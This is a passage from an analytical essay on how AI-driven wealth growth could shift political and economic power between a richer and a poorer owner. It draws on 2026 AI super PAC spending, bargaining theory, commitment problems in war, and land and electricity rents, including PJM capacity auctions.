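Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026)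 reports that Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money doesn't go into elections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker run by the writer Molly White shows a lower total of $79 million, spent by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats. The totals aren't directly comparable because the networks also spent elsewhere, including on a governor's race.

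| Race | AI super PAC money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores (Leading the Future); about $15 million for him (Public First) | Bores lost |
| North Carolina, Democratic House primary | Over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee (Public First) | Foushee won |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (two super PACs linked to Leading the Future) | Graham lost |
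| Montana, general election | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Leading the Future) | Flint lost |
| Florida, governor | Over $2 million for Byron Donalds (Leading the Future) | Donalds won |

The Bores race took up a large part of the money. Bores was an obvious target because he had co-written New York's AI safety law. Public First had about 65 percent of the AI money in the race, and its candidate still lost. This doesn't refute a relative model, because if each side's chance of winning equaled its share of the money, the side with 65 percent would lose about one time in three. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future removed an opponent without obviously gaining an ally.

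The win also provoked a reaction, roughly as expected from Becker's model. NDTV Profit reports that Bores's defeat mobilized AI safety advocates and that Brockman backed out of a second planned $25 million donation after massive pushback from OpenAI's employees. Another donor, Ron Conway, said he wouldn't give again.

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates across the whole cycle. Of these, 41 won, and two races were still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First won 10 of 17. Leading the Future has the better record on less money, but many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White found something similar in *Election results* for primary spending by AI and crypto groups combined. The groups got the result they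 wanted in 80 of 88 seats, but 28 percent of their money was spent on the losing side, which suggests that they did worst in the races where they spent most.

Leading the Future concentrated on primaries because it considered money more effective there for making candidates known and shaping their views on AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. This fits the limits of Levitt's evidence. It also means absolute amounts can matter a great deal in small contests. A few million dollars is minor for a technology company but can overwhelm a primary in which neither candidate has a rich ally.

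The November losses are weak evidence that the money failed, because we don't know how the candidates would have done without it. Democrats did well across the country, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes political conditions that cost Republicans seats in places that had looked safe. Graham might have lost by more without the $4.8 million. The same uncertainty applies in Texas, where Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans and Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

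The money does seem to have failed to outweigh voters' opinions. Two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Even winning candidates didn't always hold the views their backers had paid for. Donalds endorsed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose, and Ben McAdams, one of the group's top beneficiaries in Utah, called for federal guardrails. In Grossman and Helpman's terms, the price of the policy had risen because voters cared more about it. Miller and colleagues quote Bores calling an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". If he is right, extra spending can even reduce influence once voters know where it comes from.

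### What limits money, and whether AI would remove the limits

Votes are the most obvious limit on the political influence of wealth, because adult citizens have one each, however much they own, and firms and foundations have none. In year 20, B has 89.5 percent of the wealth and can spend it on advertising and lobbyists, but if A and B are both people, they have equal votes. AI could change how people vote without changing how many votes each has. The limit holds as long as those in power respect election results, which they may have less reason to do once they no longer need citizens' labour.

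Voters' attention is scarce too. Obedient AI could write a personal letter to every voter every hour, but voters would have no more time to read them. If persuasive messages become nearly free to produce, owners will compete to get theirs seen, and the owner who can pay most for that will have the advantage. Scarce attention therefore limits what any one owner can achieve, but it also makes an owner's share of the money matter more.

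AI might weaken this effect by also reading political messages for voters. A voter's own AI could discard advertisements, check claims and report only what the voter would want to know. B would then be spending millions to persuade a well-informed AI that works for someone else, which is probably harder than showing a voter an advertisement during a football match. But if voters rent their assistants from B, the assistants may obey B, and B would control access to the attention everyone else is bidding for.

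The economist Mancur Olson explained the third limit, free-riding, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a campaign that costs $100 would save 1,000 small owners $1 each. If each paid 10 cents, each would come out 90 cents ahead. But each also benefits if only the others pay, and anyone who funded the campaign alone would spend $100 to save $1. A single owner who stood to save the whole $1,000 would pay the $100. One large fortune can therefore have more political influence than a thousand small ones that add up to the same amount.

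AI could make organizing much easier. Each owner's AI system could find the other 999 owners, work out what each would gain, and agree to a contract under which nobody pays unless enough of the others sign. This would remove the risk of paying for a campaign that never happens. Owners would still have some temptation to stay out, because a campaign that needs 900 signatures would also help the 100 who don't sign. Requiring all 1,000 to sign would solve that problem but would let any owner hold out for better terms.

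Still, large groups have the most free-riding to reduce, while a single rich owner like B has none. By Becker's reasoning, easier organizing should therefore make large groups more effective relative to B. That should help A if many other owners also consume. B could respond by offering some of them private favours to leave the coalition, and its AI would be good at identifying whom to approach.

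Advertising also has limits, since its effects fade and each repetition adds less. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw, 2011) reports an experiment in which a Texas governor's campaign let researchers randomize where and when its television ads first ran. The ads had a large effect on voters' preferences, but most of it disappeared within about a week. Returns that diminish this quickly help the poorer side, because once A has spent enough for voters to know its case, B gains little by continuing to repeat its own.

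AI seems more likely to loosen this limit than any other. Unlike a television advertisement, an AI system can hold a different conversation with each voter, answer objections and follow up later. Extra spending might then remain effective for longer before returns diminish, and political contests would become more decisive. However, if A and B had equally persuasive systems and needed only one conversation with each voter, A could afford those conversations as easily as B could. Much depends on whether more computing power makes a system noticeably more persuasive, or whether persuasiveness levels off at a point A can reach.

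### Blocking a law is easier than passing one

A may not need to win many political contests, because it mostly wants governments to leave its property alone. The inertia that Baumgartner and his colleagues found favours groups that are content with existing law. After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A group can block such a bill with only 41 senators, enough votes in the House, or a presidential veto.

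To pass a law that strips A of its factories, B has to win at every stage of the process, while A can block the law by winning at just one. Suppose there are three stages, each decided independently, and the two owners spend everything they have, so that each owner's chance of winning a stage equals its share of the money. With 89.5 percent of the money each time, B would win all three stages about 72 percent of the time. A would keep its factories in the other 28 percent of attempts, which is nearly three times its share of the wealth. A's chances would be better still if B had other uses for its money or if voters disliked the law.

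But B can try again after each failure, so A has to win every time. At those odds, A would have about an 8 percent chance of surviving two attempts and a 2 percent chance of surviving three. Inertia also doesn't help A when A needs something new from the government, such as permission to build power stations, because then B can block it.

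## Does an owner with a smaller share lose bargaining leverage?

If B can block a power station that A wants to build, A can offer B some of the electricity in return for letting the project go ahead, rather than trying to defeat B in the legislature. Owners will probably settle many conflicts this way, because fighting uses up resources that they could otherwise divide. A's control then depends on how good a deal it can get from a much richer owner.

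### How two sides divide a gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems that economists still use. Each side has a *disagreement payoff*, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. The *surplus* is what the two sides can get together beyond the sum of their disagreement payoffs. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating two sides in identical positions the same. The only settlement that meets them all is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

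If the value each side puts on an extra dollar doesn't depend on how much it already has, each gets what it would earn without a deal plus half the surplus from cooperating. Suppose the power station would earn 100 a year if A and B cooperate. Without B, A could earn 20 from a smaller station elsewhere, and without A, B could earn 40 from another project. The surplus is therefore 40, so A gets 40 and B gets 60. If A then finds a better site where it could earn 40 alone, the surplus shrinks to 20 and A gets 50. A's leverage depends on what each owner could earn without the other, and neither owner's wealth enters the calculation.

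Wealth does matter if an extra unit of money is worth more to a poorer owner. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of wealth is worth the same. Suppose two owners with 100 and 1,000 negotiate over a surplus of 100, and each keeps its existing wealth if the talks fail. If x is what the poorer one gets, Nash's solution maximizes

ln((100 + x) / 100) × ln((1,100 − x) / 1,000)

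The maximum is at about x = 46, so they split the surplus 46 to 54. The poorer owner gets less because it would miss the money more if the deal fell through. But even with a tenth of the other side's wealth, it gets only 4 less than it would from an even split.

If both owners become ten times richer and the surplus is still 100, the split is almost even, at 49.5 to 50.5. The poorer owner has the same share of the wealth as before, but is now rich enough to walk away. Making both owners richer therefore helps the poorer one when the surplus stays fixed. If the surplus also grows tenfold, to 1,000, the split goes back to 46 to 54.

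The same formula gives these results for A and B:

| Year | A's share of wealth | A's part of a surplus of 100 | A's part of a surplus as large as both fortunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 25.5% | 49% | 45% |
| 20 | 10.5% | 49.7% | 39% |
| 40 | 1.4% | 50% | 29% |

Even when the stake grows with the economy, A's part of it falls much more slowly than A's share of the wealth. This assumes that A and B negotiate equally well, which may not be true if B can afford a more capable AI negotiator. It also assumes that neither can make the other worse off than if they had never met.

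B may be able to harm A by buying up the firms that supply it or, if nobody enforces the law, by wrecking its factories. Suppose A has 1,000, B has 10,000, and they are bargaining over a surplus of 100. B can also spend 100 to destroy 500 of A's property. If the talks fail and B carries out this threat, A will have 500 and B will have 9,900. Nash's solution then gives B the whole surplus plus about 187 of A's original wealth. A loses almost a fifth of what it had, even though B never has to destroy anything.

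If both owners were ten times richer and the threatened damage stayed at 500, the poorer owner would hand over only about 1.5 percent of its wealth. If the damage, its cost and the surplus also grew tenfold, the poorer owner would again lose almost a fifth. Growth therefore protects the poorer owner from threats of a fixed size, but not from threats that grow with the economy.

Nash's method also assumes that the threat is binding. If it isn't, the poorer owner might refuse to pay, because the richer owner would lose 100 and gain nothing by destroying the poorer owner's property. Obedient machines could make such threats more believable, because an owner could order them to retaliate automatically. They could also help the poorer owner commit to never paying.

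### Being hard to replace

An owner also has leverage if the other side would do badly without the owner's cooperation. Most people in history were needed for their labour. In *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021), Ben Garfinkel (not the Garfinkel who wrote with Skaperdas) draws on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson to explain why industrialization made ordinary people harder to ignore. Workers in cities could gather in threatening crowds, and long supply chains spread the damage from any unrest. Governments also needed mass armies, so commoners could demand political concessions before they would serve.

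Garfinkel adds that industrialists had less to fear from democracy than landowners did. Voters can divide up an estate more easily than a car factory, and a manufacturer can threaten to build elsewhere. Industrialists even gained from some redistribution, such as free schools that trained their workforce.

He expects automation to undo most of this. Strikes and draft resistance achieve nothing when machines do the work and the fighting, and revolts are less frightening when robots can suppress them. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, since a large class living on welfare payments might demand radical redistribution. He would bet against democracy in the long run, though he warns that theories about what causes democracy are very hard to confirm.

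Acemoglu and Robinson's own model depends on the fear of revolution and doesn't require workers to be necessary for production. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000), the poor can seize the country's capital, but only in occasional periods when they can organize. The rich can redistribute to prevent this, but have no reason to continue once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the redistribution last.

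For example, suppose a poor person earns 10 a year, redistribution can add at most another 10, and a revolution would give them 15 a year from then on. If people value next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, temporary redistribution will satisfy the poor only if they can threaten revolution in at least 47 percent of years. If they can threaten it less often, the rich have to extend the vote. The poor can therefore win more when they can rarely threaten revolution, because the rich would keep redistributing anyway if the threat were frequent.

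Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century without real democracy, while Britain extended the vote. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's 1831 reform bill, said its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." The 1867 reform, which followed riots in Hyde Park, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

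von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the wider evidence and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. He gives more weight to the need for soldiers, since most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around the time of major wars. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how much disorder people can cause, and the crowds that alarmed British governments didn't depend on it.

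If people won the vote because armies needed them, automation removes that leverage completely. If they won it because they could cause enough trouble, some other way of causing trouble might replace strikes and riots.

A is better placed than a worker because it owns machines, but B can learn to do without those too. Suppose A supplies a component worth 1,000 a year to B that costs A almost nothing to make. If B has no alternative, they split the gain and A gets 500. If B could build its own plant for 2,000, tying up that money at a return of 30 percent would cost it 600 a year. B would then net 400 without a deal (its disagreement payoff), so they split the remaining 600 and A gets only 300. B can afford the plant after about 12 years. A loses this leverage when B's wealth passes a threshold, and would lose just as much if its own wealth had grown as fast as B's.

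### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel argue that people could keep a say even if nobody needed their labour, because power can also come from being "sufficient for destruction." They suggest that AI might spread that kind of power widely, for example by helping people engineer viruses. A disgruntled worker who demanded $100,000 a year not to release a virus would be breaking the law, but Trammell and Patel regard that law as a political choice. They hope society can give people enough of this power to demand a say in how laws are written, but not enough to devastate the world.

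In a Nash bargain, an owner's leverage from threatening damage can increase while its share falls. Suppose A could spend 100 to destroy a tenth of whatever B owns, and both value an extra unit of money the same however rich they are. A can then demand half the difference between the damage to B and the cost to itself. This amount rises from about 9 in year 10 to about 650 in year 20 because B owns more by then.

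Paying becomes a problem when many people have the same power. Giving $100,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, roughly seven times the output of today's world economy. A much richer world could afford that, but the payments wouldn't stop someone who wanted the destruction for its own sake. B would probably prefer to spend its money on vaccines, sealed buildings and surveillance, and better defences would reduce what it had to pay.

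A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author makes a related objection in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay. Biological weapons mostly endanger people, so they threaten a state less as it comes to run on machines. If the threat did work, a large, free population would endanger the state, which would then want to restrict that population. This objection is strongest when B is a state or a firm, because a person or family could catch the virus too.

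A virus is also a clumsy bargaining tool, because it could kill the person who releases it and can't easily do a moderate amount of damage. The power to destroy therefore looks unreliable as a permanent source of income. A may gain more by using that power while it lasts to obtain something B can't later take back, as the British poor did with the vote.

### When a stronger side can't promise restraint

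War wastes resources, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they sometimes fight anyway, according to Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. In 1904 Russia was almost certain that it could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan couldn't correct the mistake by boasting, because Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A smaller owner could have the same problem if its real strength depends on something it must keep secret.

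Fearon's other main reason for war applies even when neither side has private information. If one side is going to become stronger, it can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. The other side may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same problem underlies several kinds of war.

Suppose A and B share the income from a territory over two periods. The income is 100 in the first period and 1,000 in the second, because the economy is growing. If they fight a war in either period, the winner gets all the income from then on, but the war destroys 20 percent of it. A has a 50 percent chance of winning in the first period but only a 10 percent chance in the second.

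If A fights now, it can expect half of 880, which is 440. If A waits, B can expect 720 from a war in the second period (90 percent of 800). A can't trust any promise by B to accept less than that, so A can count on at most 280 in the second period. Even if B gives A the entire 100 in the first period, A can expect no more than 380 in total, so it does better by fighting now.

A and B each expect 440 from a war now, yet both could do better by keeping the peace. If B gave A the first 100 and then 350 of the 1,000, A would end up with 450 and B with 650. B would sign that agreement today but break it in the second period, when it could get 720 by fighting. A court that could enforce the agreement against B would solve the problem.

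Growth makes war more likely in this example. If the territory were worth 100 in both periods, A would expect 80 from fighting and could get up to 128 by waiting. A gains by fighting only if the second period is worth more than five times as much as the first, because B then can't offer enough today to make up for what A will lose later. If A could invest today's payment at the economy's rate of growth, the payment might be enough, but only if B couldn't seize the investment later.

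Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts far enough and fast enough. In a simple case, income is the same in every period, power shifts only once, and both sides are very patient. The declining side then fights if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of income that survives a war, is greater than the fraction that a war destroys. With the numbers above, it fights, because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is greater than 0.2. A slower decline gives the rising side time to compensate the declining side out of current income.

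A therefore has reason to settle early and to ask for assets and legal rights instead of promises of future payments. B has more reason to wait, because its position improves over time. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that these models predict that rising states won't start wars, although weak and rising states such as Germany and Japan did go to war in the Second World War. The prediction also weighs against Garfinkel and Skaperdas's suggestion that B might want one decisive fight with A.

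Powell describes another reason B might attack, though. Even in peace, B has to pay to protect itself from A, and a successful war could end that expense. Suppose protection costs 10 next year and a war that is sure to succeed costs 100 now. With a 30 percent return, B could instead invest the 100 and earn 30 a year, which more than covers a constant cost of 10. But if the cost of protection grows by 28 percent a year along with B's wealth, B would need to set aside 500 today to cover it forever, so the war is cheaper.

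B may be able to take what A has without a war. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which one side keeps demanding territory from a defender, and each piece it gains makes it stronger in the next round. If every piece changes the balance of power only slightly, the defender never fights, because it is always at least as well off giving up the next piece. It can lose a great deal this way. It resists only when one concession would shift the balance suddenly, as giving up a mountain pass might. In Powell's version, if war destroys 20 percent of the income, the concession has to reduce the defender's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points to make war certain.

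### When does a partner's gain matter?

Scholars of international relations debated a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Liberal theorists thought states would cooperate if they all gained in absolute terms. In 1988 the realist Joseph Grieco replied that a state may refuse a profitable deal if its partner would gain more, because the partner could later use that lead against it. Even many realists accept that this concern is strongest when the partner is a powerful and hostile rival, according to the Open University's *China and the USA*.

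In the model in Powell's (1991) *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, states care only about how much they end up with, but whether they avoid relative losses depends on how damaging war would be. If the damage would be small enough to make war a real option, a relative loss now can become an absolute loss later, so states avoid relative losses. If war would be too damaging for any state to want it, they can ignore relative gains and cooperate.

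Suppose A and B each have 100, and a deal would leave A with 110 and B with 160. Either can start a war that destroys 10 percent of everything and gives the winner the rest. The ratio form of the contest function, with m = 2, gives each side's chance of winning. Without the deal, each side expects 90 from war, so neither attacks. After the deal, B wins 68 percent of the time and expects 165 from war, more than the 160 it has, so it attacks. A then expects only 78, less than the 100 it would have kept by refusing the deal.

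If war destroys 20 percent instead, B expects only 147 from attacking, so it stays at peace and A should take the extra 10. If m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the wealth, so it expects to end up with its own wealth minus the fraction that war destroys. Attacking then never makes either side richer, however unequal they are. How A should view B's gains therefore depends on how decisive and how destructive a war would be.

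Concessions work badly when military power comes from wealth, because a payment strengthens the side that receives it. If B would otherwise attack, A could try to buy peace by paying B 5. But that payment raises B's expected gain from war to 173, so A would have to pay another 8. That would leave A with 97, less than it had before the deal.

Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that the debate asked the wrong question because dividing a good is always relative. When China and India reaffirmed their existing border in 1993, India got less than it wanted and China kept what it had. Any goodwill that followed came from having an agreement and didn't change who got which land. Similarly, A and B both gain from agreeing to build the power station, but each unit of electricity can go to only one of them.

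The number of owners also matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains can seriously impede cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Suppose a trade gives A 10 and B 20. If they are the only owners, A loses 10 relative to B. If there are ten owners, A also gains 10 relative to each of the other eight. Refusing might not hold B back, since B could make the same trade with someone else. But if Trammell and Patel are right that a few owners will end up with almost everything, A will have fewer alternative partners and more reason to worry about what B does with its gains.

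## Can an owner who grows richer be priced out of land and energy?

B's gains can hurt A even if B never threatens A or breaks an agreement. Both owners need land for their factories and solar panels, and they look for it in the same market. If B's wealth grows much faster than A's, B can keep raising its bids.

### Rents that follow total wealth

Suppose a government owns all the land, divided into 100 equal plots, and two owners, A and B, each spend 1 percent of their wealth a year on renting plots. In year 0, A and B each spend 1, so each plot rents for 0.02 and each owner gets 50 plots. By year 20, A spends about 16 and B about 139. There are still 100 plots, so the rent has risen to 1.56 each, and A can rent only 10.5 of them.

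| Year | A's wealth, as a multiple of year 0 | Rent per plot, as a multiple of year 0 | Plots A can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 25.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 78 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 268 | 9,850 | 1.4 |

In year 20, A is 16 times richer but can rent only about a fifth as much land as it used to. The total amount of land is fixed and everyone spends the same fixed fraction of their wealth on renting it, so rents rise as fast as total wealth, which has grown 78-fold. A's share of the land always equals its share of total wealth, so making every owner ten times richer would change only the rent.

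A relative decline can become an absolute loss. If A needs 20 plots to house its people and run its factories, it falls below that number in year 13, while its wealth is still growing by 15 percent a year.

A could spend a larger fraction of its wealth on land. To keep all 50 plots, it would have to match B's spending on land, which in year 20 would take 8.5 percent of A's wealth. A's whole budget is 15 percent of its wealth a year, so it could do this by giving up more than half of its other purchases. By about year 25, matching B would take the whole budget. Keeping only 20 plots would cost much less, but by year 38 that would take the whole budget too.

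The example depends on a fixed supply of land. If the supply grew as fast as A's share fell, A could rent as much as before. Over the first 20 years, the number of plots would have to grow about 8 percent a year, to nearly five times the original number. Nobody can do that with land, but it may be possible with electricity.

It also depends on B wanting more land as it gets richer. B reinvests nearly all of its return, and new factories and solar farms need land. If B wanted land only for houses, it might stop at 60 plots, and A could have the other 40.

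Finally, B must have few substitutes for land. If B can build upwards or put its solar panels at sea, it will use less land as rents rise. In the example, a 1 percent rise in rent makes each owner use about 1 percent less land. If it made them use 2 percent less, A could keep all 50 plots in year 20 for 0.7 percent of its wealth instead of 8.5 percent.

### Owning land, and paying tax on it

An owner that already has the land it needs, and doesn't sell, is protected from rising rents. Suppose A owns 50 of the plots from the start. In year 20, B spends 139 on renting the other 50, or 2.8 a plot. A goes on using its own plots without paying rent, though it gives up the rent that B would pay for them.

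A tax on land value weakens this protection, because the tax rises with rents. If the government takes half of what each plot could earn in rent, A owes about 70 in year 20, out of the 246 it spends that year. The tax bill grows with B's wealth, at 28 percent a year, while A's budget grows at 15 percent. In about year 32 the tax equals A's whole budget, and A has to start selling. A tax of one tenth of the rent delays this until year 47, while a tax of the full rent makes A no better off than a tenant.

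How the government uses the money matters as much as the tax rate. Suppose it owns the other 50 plots, collects the full rent on all 100, and divides the money equally between A and B. In year 20 A pays 139 and gets 139 back, so it can stay on its land indefinitely. An equal dividend protects any owner that uses no more than an average amount of land, however small its share of the wealth. But if B persuades the government to spend the money on B's projects, the same tax will force A off its land.

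Trammell and Patel see good reasons to tax land more heavily than machines, since landlords can't move land abroad and a tax won't reduce the amount of it. They also point out that the value of a field is hard to separate from the value of its irrigation system. If assessors get this wrong, A could pay extra tax on improvements it made itself.

### Machines that compete with people for land

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, make a similar argument about workers and machines. In their model, machines can do everything that workers do, and production also needs some other input. If that input is capital, which machines can make more of, workers' share of income shrinks toward zero, but their wages may not fall. If it is something that nobody can make more of, such as land, the growing number of machines drives up its price. Real wages then fall,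 and landowners get all the gains.

Workers can lose out even if land isn't used in production. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city with its economic activity at the centre. Rich people take the homes nearby, so workers have to live further out and spend more time commuting, even though their wages buy as many manufactured goods as before.

Korinek and Stiglitz then imagine AI systems that nobody owns, competing with people for the resources both need to survive and multiply. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that scarcity of such resources limits the size of a population. Machines keep getting better at turning energy and silicon into more machines, while people need about as much food and space as they always did. At first the machines mostly need materials that people have little use for, so people benefit from cheap goods. Later the machines bid up the price of land and energy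 until many people can't afford them. Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population could then shrink without anybody starving, because people who can't afford space and education for children would have fewer of them.

Korinek and Stiglitz's remedy is to stop people from selling their land to machines, which would create a kind of human "reservation." Energy gets used up, so people would also need a permanent right to a certain amount of it each year, or an income that rises with its price. Without such rules, Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to sell, because they may be less patient than machines and because machines may earn more from the land and so offer more for it.

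If the machines are obedient, the second motive mostly disappears. A's machines can use a plot as productively as B's can, so B has no special reason to value it more. Impatience is still a problem, because A is a consuming owner and a sale would pay for a lot of consumption. After the sale, A would be a tenant paying the rents in the table.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that richer parties may outbid people for land and energy. In the online discussion of their paper, one commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power if AI-run companies kept paying them the profits. The rent example suggests how this could happen, since A's purchasing power over land falls by four fifths even though A receives everything its machines earn.

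### How much do natural resources earn?

Land and other natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, who cite Eden and Kuruc (2024). That share is much lower than in the distant past and has so far shown few signs of rebounding. People have found more resources and learned to produce more from each acre and tonne.

This helps A, but less than it seems to. If resources keep earning 5 percent of income while the economy grows 78-fold, their total earnings also grow 78-fold. For those earnings to grow no faster than A's wealth, the resource share would have to fall from 5 percent to about 1 percent within 20 years. It helps A more that resources take up only 5 percent of a budget, which leaves plenty of room to spend more on them. A could double its spending on land with little effect on the rest of its budget for a while.

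The same figure implies that owning land won't do much to restore A's share of total wealth. Trammell and Patel note that even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they probably wouldn't earn more than 5 percent of world income for a long time, if ever. A's land still protects A's ability to build and grow things, even if A's share of total wealth stays small.

Trammell and Patel think the share is low now but will approach 100 percent near technological maturity, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though this may be a long way off. According to Korinek and Stiglitz, land's share of income will grow if machines are a poor substitute for land. Inventors would then have a strong reason to find ways to use less land, and in the long run the economy could grow only as fast as they found them.

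The 5 percent also leaves out most of the value of land in cities, which comes from being near other people. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017) compiled house prices for 14 advanced economies since 1870. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed roughly level until the middle of the twentieth century and then rose strongly. Rising land prices account for about 80 percent of the increase since the Second World War. It makes sense that land became the expensive part of housing as people grew richer, since builders can add houses but not land near the centre of London.

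Trammell and Patel expect location to matter less when people no longer need to live near their work. Today, the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They imagine quadrillionaires competing for the world's most beautiful beach but ignoring ordinary houses around Kansas City. If they are right, A might be priced out of the seaside early on but still be able to rent farmland easily until solar panels start to cover it.

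### Data centres and the price of electricity

The AI industry already competes with households for electricity. PJM Interconnection runs the power grid in all or part of 13 American states and holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand is highest. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) report in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, written for New Jersey's utility regulator, that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $325 for 2028–29. A price cap stopped it from rising further in the last three auctions.

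PJM's independent market monitor estimated that large new users of electricity, mostly data centres, raised customers' total payments in the capacity auction for 2026–27 by 82.1 percent but raised the amount of capacity by only 0.7 percent. Without the price cap, they would have nearly quadrupled payments and raised capacity by 5.1 percent.

The monitor's president told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $29.4 billion, or 46 percent, of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. Many of these data centres don't exist yet, but their expected demand still raised the price. In the December 2025 auction, forecasts for unbuilt data centres accounted for about $6.2 billion, according to an earlier Utility Dive report.

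Utilities pass these costs on to their customers. Average electricity bills in New Jersey were 17 to 20 percent higher in 2025 than in 2024, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute part of the rise to capacity prices. Bills rose much less than the elevenfold increase in auction prices because capacity is only one of several charges on a bill (Southern Maryland News Net, *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland*, 2026). Data centres haven't priced New Jersey families out of electricity.

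PJM (2025) announced that the December 2025 auction was the first in which the whole region fell short of its reliability requirement, although economists would normally expect such high prices to attract new power stations. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* puts the gap at 6,517 megawatts and attributes it to a surge in demand from data centres and supply-chain problems. The next auction missed its target by a similar margin.

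Electricity supply responds slowly because power stations take longer to build than data centres. According to Lahvis and colleagues, a data centre can be running within two or three years, while planning and permits alone take at least three and a half years for a conventional power station. New gas projects have waited an average of 7.4 years between applying to join the grid and getting an agreement. Manufacturers can make 60 to 70 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, but at the end of 2025 they had orders for 110 gigawatts.

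Electricity isn't scarce in the way land is, and these delays should eventually end. Developers recently applied to connect about 220 gigawatts of new generation to PJM's grid, more than the region's expected 2026 summer peak demand of 156 gigawatts, although many such projects never get built. But a delay does more harm when wealth is growing fast. In 7.4 years, A becomes 2.8 times richer and B 6.2 times richer. If the electricity supply didn't change in that time and both owners spent a constant fraction of their wealth on it, A would have to cut its use by 38 percent. AI might shorten the wait by speeding up engineering studies and turbine production.

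Households also have votes, which give them some protection that A might lack. The price cap followed an outcry over the cost of electricity, and New Jersey is starting reforms to make data centres bear more of the costs and risks of supplying them. But a cap doesn't create any electricity, and if there isn't enough on the hottest afternoon of the year, regulators or grid operators will decide who goes without.

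### What it would take to keep everyone alive

Suppose each of the world's eight billion people used 10 kilowatts, roughly what an average American uses today across all forms of energy. Together they would use 80 terawatts, or about 0.05 percent of the 174,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth receives. Korinek and Stiglitz say that people already use about 0.1 percent, but that would be about 22 kilowatts each, which looks far too high.

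Collecting that energy would take a larger fraction of the world's land than of its sunlight, since solar farms miss most of the sunlight that reaches Earth and convert only part of the rest. If a solar farm produces 10 watts per square metre of ground, averaged over day and night, each person needs 1,000 square metres. Eight billion people would need 8 million square kilometres, or about 5 percent of the world's land. Nuclear power or panels in orbit would need less land.

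Several replies to *Gradual Disempowerment* argue that keeping people alive is cheap. One commenter estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1 percent of world output, and expected this share to fall as AI grows the economy. Another objected that food alone is too low a standard, since living as comfortably as people do now takes all of the world's current output. But in an economy 78 times larger, that would be little more than 1 percent of output if prices stayed the same.

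The prices of land and energy might change, but this matters less for the world as a whole than for A. If people need 5 percent of the land, and land earns 5 percent of all income, then the land they need costs 0.25 percent of all income, however high rents go. Even if land earned all the income in the world, the land they need would cost only 5 percent of that income.

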